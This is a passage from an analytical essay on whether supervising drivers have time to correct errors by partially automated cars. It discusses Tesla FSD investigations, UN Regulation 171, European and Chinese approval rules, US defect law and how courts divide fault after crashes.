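Premise 4 of the argument is that no warning or display closes the gap between the time a driver needs to correct an error and the time available. Better design could make this false for some errors. An alert can help the driver recognise an error sooner, and a display of the car's planned path lets the driver start to recognise it before the car moves. Drivers who already have a hand on the wheel, or who steer together with the system, can begin a correction sooner after deciding to make one. Driver monitoring, which uses sensors to estimate whether the driver's eyes are on the road or hands are on the wheel, makes it more likely that the driver is watching when an error begins, but it gives no extra time to a driver who is already watching.

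The table shows how a few tenths of a second in response time affect the earlier steering example, where the system accelerates the car sideways at 1 m/s² and the driver corrects at 3 m/s². One driver responds after 1.27 s, the average under partial automation in the crosswind experiment. The other responds after 2 s, close to the 90th percentile of drivers' response times.

| Safeguard | Furthest drift, 1.27 s driver | Furthest drift, 2 s driver |
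|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 m | 2.67 m |
| Hand already on the wheel (saves 0.3 s) | 0.63 m | 1.93 m |
| Planned path shown 0.5 s before the car moves | 0.40 m | 1.50 m |
| Planned path shown 1 s before the car moves | 0.05 m | 0.67 m |

The tyres reach the line after the car moves 0.8 m sideways, and the car touches an oncoming one in the centre of its lane after 1.6 m. A hand on the wheel therefore keeps the average driver in the lane, but the slower driver still collides. Showing the path one second early keeps both in the lane. This assumes that drivers respond as quickly to a display as to the car moving, which is probably optimistic.

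### Alerts and undetected errors

A system cannot warn the driver of an error it has not detected. If it mistakes a repaired crack in the road for the edge of the lane, its measurements will show that the car is well centred, and it will give no alert.

There are two partial ways around this. A separate mechanism with its own sensors can check the first one for errors. Or the system can detect that its cameras have a poor view and warn the driver to be ready, even though it can't predict what error will follow. Tesla's cars have a function that does the second, which NHTSA calls degradation detection.

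An alert about poor conditions is hard to tune because, with any detector that is sometimes wrong, reducing false alarms means missing more failures. As an invented example, suppose that glare or fog causes one dangerous failure in 10,000 minutes of driving, and that a detector catches 90% of these failures but also raises a false alarm every 1,000 minutes. Drivers then get about 11 false alarms for each true one, and many will learn to ignore them. Engineers could raise the threshold so that false alarms come only once in 10,000 minutes, but the detector might then catch only 60% of the failures. Drivers would have good reason to take an alert seriously, but four failures in ten would come without one, up from one in ten.

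### Glare, fog and dust: PE24031 and EA26002

NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's degradation detection since October 2024, when it opened PE24031 after four reported crashes in poor visibility with FSD in use. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

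At motorway speed, an alert "immediately before" is far too late. At 70 mph, with the same braking as in the earlier examples, a surprised driver who takes 1.5 s to start braking needs the alert at least 4.1 s before the car would reach a stationary vehicle. If supervising a Level 2 system slows the driver as much as it did in Young and colleagues' results, the alert must come more than 5 s before.

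On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars. Tesla had begun to update the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update could have affected at most three of the nine crashes. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original and the updated versions, and it is examining six more recent incidents. It also thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

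NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, requires Tesla to report how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after the obstruction first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. A system that alerts the driver soon after recognising the problem could still warn too late if it was slow to recognise it. The agency also asks what Tesla did to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real problems.

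In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is supervising properly is watching the road, so they can easily miss a silent message on the screen, but they can hear a chime without looking away. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since drivers tire of chimes that turn out to mean nothing.

Another question concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to the limits of moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, which Tesla began to do in mid-2021. Radar still works in glare that blinds a camera, so it could serve as the separate check that a camera-only system lacks.

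These crashes are better evidence for premise 4 than for premise 3, the claim that even an attentive driver sometimes needs more time than the error leaves. In most glare a driver can see that the sun is low, and can slow down or take over before anything goes wrong, but cannot see how badly the glare has affected the cameras. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. Some of Tesla's publicity would not have helped them understand this. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a video post which said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

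Tesla's 24 answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the data on individual crashes and the list of alerts. The explanation for removing the chime was still due in August. The agency does not appear to have published any of the answers, closed the case or announced a recall.

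### The Xiaomi crash in Tongling

The crash mentioned earlier, in which a warning came too late and three students died, happened on an expressway near Tongling, China, on 29 March 2025. According to Xiaomi's timeline, published a few days later, the students' SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h using the company's Level 2 motorway system when it approached roadworks that closed its lane. The system detected an obstacle, alerted the driver and began to slow the car. About a second later the driver took over. The car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the alert, and its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h.

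That response was about as fast as surprised drivers usually manage, so a slow reaction does not explain the crash. The timeline gives times only in whole seconds, which is too coarse to show whether anyone could have stopped in time. Assuming the car slowed evenly, it was 59 m from the barrier at the alert if it hit two seconds later. Stopping from 116 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 87 m, so the car would have hit the barrier even if the driver had braked instantly. If it hit four seconds after the alert, it was 118 m away and the driver had about one second to start braking.

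However, the driver may have had time to respond before the alert, because a cone or a warning light may have been visible well before the system reacted. If the closure was recognisable from 200 m, for example, a watching driver had 3.5 s to start braking. The crash is therefore strong evidence that a takeover request can come too late to be useful, but much weaker evidence that an attentive driver could not have avoided the barrier.

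Late alerts may also do some harm. A driver who has received several timely takeover requests may start to treat the absence of one as a sign that all is well. In Nkusi and colleagues' simulator, people who had practised with announced errors still coped badly with silent ones. BMW's participants in Phoenix were also slower when the drift came without an alert, even though they had already corrected one drift.

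### Showing the driver the planned path

The main limit on alerts is that the system cannot warn of an error it has not detected. A display of the planned path avoids this limit. If the system is about to steer into the oncoming lane by mistake, that movement is still in its plan, so a screen can show it to someone who will recognise it as wrong.

How early a display can show the driver a manoeuvre depends on when the system plans it. If the system commits to a lane change two seconds ahead, the display can give two seconds' warning. If the software revises its plan and turns the wheel a tenth of a second later, the driver gets only a tenth of a second. If a fault in the steering motor moves the wheels, the display will show a normal planned path while the car leaves it. Displays are therefore most promising for smooth, planned errors such as a wrong lane change, which are also the hardest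 for a driver to recognise from the car's movement alone.

Where the display appears also matters. An ordinary screen shows the road as the system perceives it. If the system misplaces the edge of the lane, the screen shows the car centred between two lines, one of which does not exist, and the driver can discover the error only by comparing the picture with the road. A projection onto the windscreen would make that comparison easier, because the planned path would lie over the real markings. For each crash in EA26002, NHTSA has asked Tesla for a recreation of what the screen would have displayed and a rendering of the path the system planned. If the two differ, the plan could have contained an error that the screen did not show.

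Looking at a screen also takes the driver's eyes off the road. Suppose that one lane movement in 10,000 is wrong, as in the earlier example, and that the driver checks the screen for half a second before every movement. The driver then spends 5,000 s, or almost an hour and a half, looking away from the road for each wrong movement the screen shows. A car ahead may brake during that time. A display at the edge of the driver's normal view, or a tone before unusual manoeuvres only, would reduce the time spent looking away. But the tone brings back the problem of false alarms, and it depends on the system classifying the manoeuvre correctly.

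Drivers also have to understand what they see. Before surveying owners of Level 2 cars for *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) showed people a picture of the instrument display from their make of car and asked where it showed the set speed, whether the system had detected a vehicle ahead, and whether it was helping to steer. About half of those who reached this task failed it. The task was meant to screen out people who did not own such a system, and some of those who failed probably did not, so the share of owners who were confused is likely to be lower. Still, the questions covered the most basic information such a display gives, and a moving path is harder to interpret than a symbol.

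A display could make a driver trust the car more or less. In Kenny and colleagues' trial, a safety driver became more cautious near cyclists after seeing what the software was basing its decisions on, which revealed a fault. But a display that has been right every day for a year gives the driver a reason to check less carefully, and a line curving to the left may persuade the driver that the car has detected something worth avoiding. To test for this, an experiment would have to include a wrong manoeuvre that the participants did not expect, because measuring only how much they liked or trusted the display would miss it.

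### What attention sensors measure

Driver monitoring measures behaviour, which only partly reveals attention. Wiggerich notes that production cars can assess whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver has understood the situation. In his own test, the Autopilot users had to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, and the car warned them if they let go. Half of them still hit the stationary target or came within one second of hitting it, while none of the manual drivers came that close.

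Steering-wheel sensors and cameras miss different kinds of inattention. *Bringing a Vehicle to a Controlled Stop*, by Saito, Itoh and Inagaki, describes how Tesla's Autosteer asks drivers to apply a slight turning force when it does not detect their hands, and eventually stops the car if they keep ignoring the request. A driver can satisfy this check while reading a phone. A camera can detect the phone use, but sunglasses or a mask may prevent software from reading facial expressions, and the signs of drowsiness vary from person to person. Neither sensor can detect that a driver looking straight ahead is thinking about something else.

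Even perfect monitoring leaves the errors that attentive drivers fail to correct. Suppose that drivers look away 30% of the time, and that they correct 90% of a certain kind of error when watching and none when looking away. Then 37% of these errors go uncorrected. If monitoring cuts the time spent looking away to 10%, the figure falls to 19%. If monitoring eliminates looking away, 10% of the errors still go uncorrected.

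That improvement also depends on how strict the monitoring is, which a manufacturer can change with a software update. In a message to Tesla, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, raised concerns about a function that would recommend FSD to drivers presumed to be drowsy. She also cited public statements that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that Tesla was moving towards fewer reminders. The agency's July letter quotes a later post in which Musk replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to a user who asked about texting while using FSD.

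The drowsy-driver function has some merit, because a system that keeps the car in its lane may well prevent a crash that a driver who is nodding off would otherwise have caused. But such a driver cannot correct the system's errors, so the benefit depends on the system hardly ever making any. A manufacturer that relies on the system being that dependable is no longer treating the driver as the safeguard, and Topka's objection was that a Level 2 system requires the driver to be one.

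Saito and colleagues tried a different check, which tests whether the driver acts. When their simulated car was within a second of leaving its lane, the system steered just enough to hold it half a metre inside the line and left it there. An alert driver would notice and steer back to the centre. If the driver did not do so within ten seconds, the system centred the car itself and braked gently to a stop. Twenty students tried this during an hour of monotonous driving after lunch, in a room kept at 26 °C to make them sleepy. The system brought the car to a controlled stop in some cases, but the researchers concluded that it did not identify drowsy drivers promptly or accurately enough, because drowsiness was only indirectly linked to drifting.

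The sequence is also slow. After the ten-second wait, braking from 100 km/h at the system's rate of 0.1 g takes another 28 s and almost 400 m. This is reasonable when a driver has fallen asleep on a straight expressway, but far too slow when an error has to be corrected in about a second.

Consumer ratings mostly assess whether a car has such features. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partially automated systems. Its criteria included whether they monitored both gaze and hands and how quickly their alerts escalated. It rated eleven systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. Euro NCAP's 2018 and 2020 gradings also relied on experts examining the design. Wiggerich criticises the European approach, arguing that nobody had measured how these features affect what drivers do.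 A good rating would be a reason to expect fewer lapses in attention, but it would not show how many attentive drivers can correct a swerve.

### Hands on the wheel

Keeping a hand on the wheel helps an attentive driver. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers steered sooner, and with smaller corrections, when their hands were already on the wheel. They also cite Larsson and colleagues, who found that people who had been driving hands-free tended to drift further from the centre of the lane while intervening.

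Victor and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear benefit from requiring hands on the wheel, and fka's report for the German car industry found that hands-free driving did not delay interventions. The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Having a hand on the wheel does not speed up the response of a driver who sees an obstacle but expects the car to deal with it. Hands-on supervision should therefore help least when the car fails to act, and most when it suddenly steers the wrong way, because a hand already on the wheel can resist at once.

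A rule requiring hands on the wheel does not ensure that drivers keep them there. In the survey, many owners whose systems had this requirement believed they could drive hands-free for extended periods. Tesla's manuals require hands on the wheel, but in its July letter NHTSA asks the company to list every acceptable hand position and provide any research on how these positions affect reaction times. A system that monitors drivers' eyes and succeeds in keeping them on the road may be safer than one that requires hands on the wheel but accepts an occasional tug, although its driver starts to respond about 0.3 s later when the car swerves.

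### Steering together with the system

Some systems let the driver steer within the lane while lane centring stays on, for example to move away from a lorry while passing it. Engineers call this cooperative steering. The driver often has a hand on the wheel and feels the system's small adjustments, including some too slight to see, so the wheel also works as a display of what the system is doing. The driver can use this display without looking away from the road.

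In tests by IIHS, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were cooperative, meaning that they stayed on when the driver steered from one side of the lane to the other. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise switched off their lane centring. Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of these four systems between August 2023 and March 2024. Most owners of each system thought it was cooperative, including owners of Autopilot and Super Cruise.

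The researchers then showed the owners videos of their make of car on a motorway, first on an empty stretch and then passing a pickup with a trailer. In one video the pickup kept close to the line between the lanes, and in another it had just been swerving. In all three situations, owners of cooperative systems were more likely to want to steer towards one side of the lane. They were also more likely to want their hands on the wheel when passing the pickup.

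Hands-free driving does not easily explain this difference, because each group contained one system that allows it and one that does not. But people who choose a Ford or a Nissan may differ in other ways from people who choose a Tesla or a Cadillac, and drivers who say how they would respond to a situation in a video may not do the same on the road. The result makes it plausible that cooperative steering keeps drivers involved. To show that it also makes them react faster, researchers would have to test both kinds of system with the same steering error.

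Drivers can be confused about who is steering whether the system stays on or switches off. The argument for switching off is that a driver may otherwise think the system is off and be surprised when it turns the wheel. But after it switches off, a driver may think it is still steering. In some of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA studied, the driver seems to have turned off Autopilot's steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. A driver who wrongly thinks the system is cooperative, as most of the Tesla owners did, could easily make that mistake.

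Cooperative steering has its own weakness when the system is wrong. Suppose the system is following a false lane line towards a barrier. The driver steers back, feels the car respond and relaxes, but the system is still following the line and steers towards the barrier again. A sensible compromise would be to keep lane centring on during gentle steering within the lane, but switch it off after a firm override, with a sound to tell the driver that it is off. A firm override suggests that the system is steering where the driver does not want to go, so it should stay off until the driver turns it back on.

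## Limits on the system and responsibility for its errors

Warnings, displays and attention checks help drivers correct some errors in time, but not all. Regulators can address the rest by approving a system only if the driver can always correct what it does, as in Europe, or by acting on defects after the system is on sale, as in the United States. The timing of an error also affects who is to blame for a crash, since it is hard to blame drivers who had no time to prevent it.

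### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 governs "driver control assistance systems", its term for Level 2. The original text took effect on 22 September 2024, and the EU's legal database lists it as in force. In that text, UNECE directly addresses premise 3 by requiring that whatever the system does, including when it fails, "remain controllable for the driver". The design must allow for the driver's reaction time, so that the driver can intervene safely at any moment, even during a manoeuvre.

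Read literally, the controllability clause rules out any command that an attentive driver lacks the time to correct, but it specifies no reaction time and no minimum share of drivers who must succeed. UNECE uses the clause's wording, "shall be designed to", for requirements that are hard to verify by measuring performance and easier to check by examining the design. The manufacturer describes how its design keeps the car controllable, and the approval authority assesses that description alongside track and road tests.

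The missing figure can determine whether an error counts as controllable. In the earlier example, the system accelerates the car sideways at 1 m/s² with an oncoming car 1.6 m away, and the driver must begin correcting within about 1.5 s. A manufacturer that assumes drivers respond in 1.2 s, the top of the German range for urgent steering in manual driving, can call this error controllable. But according to the estimate based on the crosswind experiment, a quarter of supervising drivers would respond too late.

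Suppose an authority required that 99% of drivers be able to avoid the oncoming car. On the same assumptions, the slowest 1% take more than 3.3 s, so the system would have to limit sideways acceleration to about 0.27 m/s². A lane change would then take about seven seconds instead of four, which is slow but workable. But the limit could not apply in bends, where a car often needs far more sideways acceleration just to stay in its lane. A system that can supply the extra acceleration can also wrongly stop supplying it, so no cap on steering can make every error correctable if the car is still to go round corners.

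UNECE lists other ways to keep a car controllable, such as adjusting its position in the lane and taking account of the type of road. Moving 30 cm away from an oncoming car gives the driver more space without weakening the steering. UNECE also repeats Regulation 79's limits on sideways acceleration and jerk for lane keeping.

Its other duties are easier to check:

- The driver must be able to override the system or switch it off safely at any time.
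- After a failure, the system must reduce its assistance gradually if that is safe.
- The system must monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, give warnings, and eventually stop the car if the driver does not respond. UNECE acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind.
- The system may not begin a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, if it detects that the driver is disengaged or that a collision is likely.

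The driver must also command or confirm a manoeuvre or, if the system starts it unasked, receive "sufficient notice to react". The original text left blank the detailed rules for manoeuvres that the system starts unasked. A first series of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted, provides for these manoeuvres and for systems that do not prompt the driver to hold the wheel. A UN working party sent a second series for a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative worried that the changes might bring these systems too close to automated driving.

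Advance notice helps the driver only when the system classifies its next action as a manoeuvre. A system following a false lane line into the oncoming lane does not classify this as a manoeuvre, so it gives the driver no notice.

UNECE also accepts that manoeuvres may not always comply with every country's traffic rules, and writes that the driver's continued involvement is "deemed to compensate for this". That is reasonable for an unfamiliar parking restriction, but for a red light or a lane of oncoming traffic, UNECE is assuming that the driver has enough time to intervene, which the manufacturer ought to demonstrate.

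### The European approval of Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. RDW based the approval on Regulation 171 and on exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, according to Electrek (2026). Article 39 lets an authority approve technology that does not fit the existing rules if the manufacturer shows that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require.

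Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them available and watch the road. The system temporarily locks out drivers who are repeatedly inattentive. The driver remains responsible throughout. RDW requires monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority and its checks of Tesla's data. RDW says the system is safer than other driver assistance because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. Monitoring works well against inattention, but it doesn't help a driver who is watching and has too little time to react. The explanation does not mention a trial in which ordinary drivers faced an unexpected steering error.

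Tesla's evidence has a similar gap. The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation that found Tesla had compared FSD cars driven by its professional engineers with ordinary owners' cars. Engineers testing a system expect it to make mistakes, so their record is weak evidence of how quickly a surprised owner would respond.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. If the system makes one dangerous wrong input per million miles, as in the earlier example, it would have made about 15 over that distance. The expected number of crashes is 0.15 if drivers correct 99% of those inputs, and about two if they correct only 86%. Even at the lower rate, there is a 12% chance of no crashes. The Dutch record is encouraging, but too short to establish that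 nearly all drivers can cope.

The Finnish regulator has examined sudden errors more openly. Traficom (2026) describes the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's primary means of managing risk. It also notes that Tesla's manual warns of sudden, unexpected manoeuvres, and that a driver taking over must first move their hands to a steering wheel that may already be turning. Traficom concludes that the driver must be able to anticipate the system's errors because it can act faster than a person. A driver can do this at a junction where the car has gone wrong before, but not when an error follows no recognisable pattern.

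Under pressure from France, Germany and other countries, Tesla has since tightened driver monitoring, renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and lowered the cap on how far drivers can set it to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW announced its approval of the lower cap on 3 November. The original text of Regulation 171 does not let drivers set any such default margin. The lower cap should also help with steering errors, because for the same movement of the wheel, a car going 50% over the limit accelerates sideways about 2.25 times as hard as one at the limit, and a car going 10% over about 1.2 times as hard.

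The system still lacks EU-wide approval. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries have approved it nationally, and that France said on 4 December it would vote in favour at a meeting on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals, and the Dutch one would lapse after six months, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the European Commission requires further safety changes before approval.

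The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected soon after the Dutch decision. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the system appears to go beyond even the second series of amendments to Regulation 171. If so, the approval depends more on the exemptions than on the regulation, and the evidence for equivalent safety becomes more important.

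### China's mandatory standard

China has issued a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In 2026, 70% of new passenger cars sold there have such a system, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The standard covers single-lane systems, multi-lane systems and those that follow a navigation route, and sets requirements for their functions, data recording, displays and user training.

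An industry official quoted in City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* says updates affecting automated control will have to pass safety validation, including road tests, before release. This could catch errors that an update introduces. He also expects recorded data to establish within seconds whether a human or the system was driving. That would settle many disputes, but a court would still need to know whether the human had time to intervene.

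### The US defect process

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal standard sets minimum performance requirements for Level 2 systems. NHTSA relies instead on its authority to act on defects. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer must recall cars with a safety-related defect even if they meet every standard. The Act defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in them.

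The Act does not define how much risk is unreasonable, so courts have had to decide. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a defect can exist if a more than negligible number of parts fail, and that failures under foreseeable misuse count. In 1977 the same court upheld a finding that steering parts prone to breaking posed an unreasonable risk, even though they had caused few injuries.

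For a Level 2 system, a rare swerve into oncoming traffic could therefore be an unreasonable risk while thousands of brief slowdowns are not. NHTSA closed its phantom braking case despite some 25,900 incidents because it saw little danger in them. The agency also does not have to show that an error was impossible for drivers to correct. If many drivers foreseeably fail to correct it, whether because they are slow or distracted, the risk to the public is the same.

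If NHTSA's investigation finds a defect and the manufacturer refuses a recall, the agency can order one, but the manufacturer can force the agency to prove the defect in court. Most cases end earlier with a voluntary recall. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD Beta, partly because they might go straight from turn-only lanes, and issued a software update. NHTSA's 2025 investigation includes reports of the same kind of error, so the update may not have been enough.

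The American approach lets regulators learn from errors that nobody foresaw, and a manufacturer can quickly send a correction to the whole fleet. But the errors have to happen on public roads first. If FSD made one dangerous wrong input per million miles, drivers would face about 1,000 in every billion miles. NHTSA took more than four years to close its phantom braking case.

Approval in advance also has drawbacks. TechCentral.ie notes that a European authority tests each update before release. This can delay repairs as well as new faults. If supervised driving prevents crashes overall, delaying it also leads to more deaths. A sensible combination would be to set a minimum controllability for each kind of error before sale, then check it against records from customers' cars. The monthly reports to RDW could supply some of that evidence if they include errors that drivers corrected.

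### When the driver is responsible

After a crash, the usual case for blaming the supervising driver can be set out like this:

1. The driver had a duty to watch the system and correct its errors.
2. The system made an error, and the driver did not correct it in time.
3. The driver could have corrected it in time.
4. Someone who has a duty to prevent harm, and could have prevented it, is responsible if they don't.

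Therefore, the driver is responsible for the harm.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of Level 2 and from the terms on which manufacturers sell these systems. Premise 2 has to be checked against the logs. Premise 4 is plausible, though it does not make the driver the only person responsible.

Premise 3 is false whenever the time needed exceeded the time available, even if the driver was looking at a phone. Such a driver was careless, and the police may have good reason to prosecute, but the carelessness did not cause the collision if an attentive driver would have crashed too.

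Many errors are ones that only some attentive drivers correct. Mole and colleagues found that most of the variation in response times in their experiment was between responses by the same person. A driver who took 1.8 s might have taken 1.2 s on another occasion, so in one sense they could have prevented the crash. But if a quarter of attentive drivers respond that slowly, a slow response is bad luck rather than negligence.

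A manufacturer can reply that the driver made the relevant choice earlier, by switching the system on after reading that it might suddenly do the wrong thing. We blame drunk drivers for their earlier choice to drink and drive, even if by the time of the crash they can no longer react quickly enough. The reply has some force when a driver uses the system on a road where it has already swerved. It is much weaker when the only warning applies to every road, because the driver cannot learn from it which roads to avoid and could heed it fully only by never using the system.

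### Manufacturers, moral crumple zones and computer drivers

Manufacturers argue that they should not pay for a driver's recklessness. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a trade association made this argument in support of Tesla's appeal in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Drivers who expect the manufacturer to pay might also watch the road less. The manufacturers' position is strongest when the driver ignored an obvious hazard, but it gives no reason to blame an attentive driver whose car swerved. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products.

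Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation even if the operator had little control over it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

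A supervising driver who has half a second to correct a swerve fits this description well. But this warning about misplaced blame isn't enough by itself to determine which blame is misplaced. The San Antonio driver had a clear line of sight for 12 s and barely looked at the road, so blaming him is at least partly fair. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator still has to compare the time the driver needed to react with the time available.

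In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen, a law professor, and Koopman argue that the law should hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human one, and that the manufacturer should be responsible when it falls short. Under this rule, a computer that steered into oncoming traffic would be negligent if a human who did the same would be. The victim would not have to find the flaw in the software or show how a better design would have avoided it, which usually takes expensive experts.

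One objection is that a Level 2 manufacturer never promised a complete driver, because a human is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Making the manufacturer pay for every mistake could also raise the price of a system that prevents crashes overall. The more serious difficulty is that the rule does not specify how to divide liability when the computer errs and the human fails to correct it. In a companion paper on shared driving, Widen and Koopman argue that the law should reflect what people can realistically do as supervisors. Determining this requires the same evidence about response times as the responsibility argument.

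### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot engaged. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla says McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

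In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

McGee was distracted and probably could have prevented the crash by watching the road, so the case is not evidence for premise 3 of the timing argument. It is relevant to responsibility because the jury found both McGee and the manufacturer at fault. McGee's obvious failure to prevent the crash did not excuse the manufacturer. An attentive driver whose car swerved would have a stronger case against the manufacturer, but would first have to prove that the system commanded the swerve.

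How fault is divided also matters more when the driver sues. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so nobody could blame them for poor supervision. In many US states, an injured driver whom a jury finds mostly at fault recovers no damages.

The verdict may not stand. Three state attorneys general have asked the federal appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs told the court in September 2026 that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety. Tesla maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, and the appeal was still pending in November, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash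 Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

### Standard reaction times in court

If McGee had been watching, the court would have had to decide whether he responded quickly enough. An accident reconstruction expert usually answers this by working out when a driver could have recognised the danger, adding a standard reaction time, and calculating whether braking or steering from that moment would have prevented the collision. Standard reaction times come mostly from people driving manually.

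If a driver must begin correcting a 1 m/s² steering error within 1.5 s to miss an oncoming car, an expert using this method with a standard time of 1.2 s would conclude that the crash was avoidable. By the earlier estimates, about 98% of people steering by hand would respond in time, but only about 75% of supervising drivers would. A court that accepted the expert's conclusion would be blaming the other 25% of supervising drivers for not responding as quickly as people doing a different task.

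The point from which a driver's reaction is timed can matter as much as the reaction time. Most of the drivers in the Ingolstadt bend began to steer around two seconds or more after the car started to drift, but only about 0.8 s after its tyre reached the centre line. Experts could therefore judge the same drivers slow or quick, depending on which starting point they use. Timing should start when an attentive supervisor could reasonably have concluded that the movement was wrong, but experts may disagree about when that was.

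The reaction times of manual drivers are sometimes a fair standard for supervising drivers. A driver who knows that the car swerves at a certain junction, and has a hand on the wheel, may respond as quickly as someone steering. Some supervising drivers are slow because they are inattentive, so not every slow response should be excused as normal. But if the law permits hands-free driving, as the Dutch approval does, a court should not blame the driver for the 0.3 s it takes to reach the wheel.
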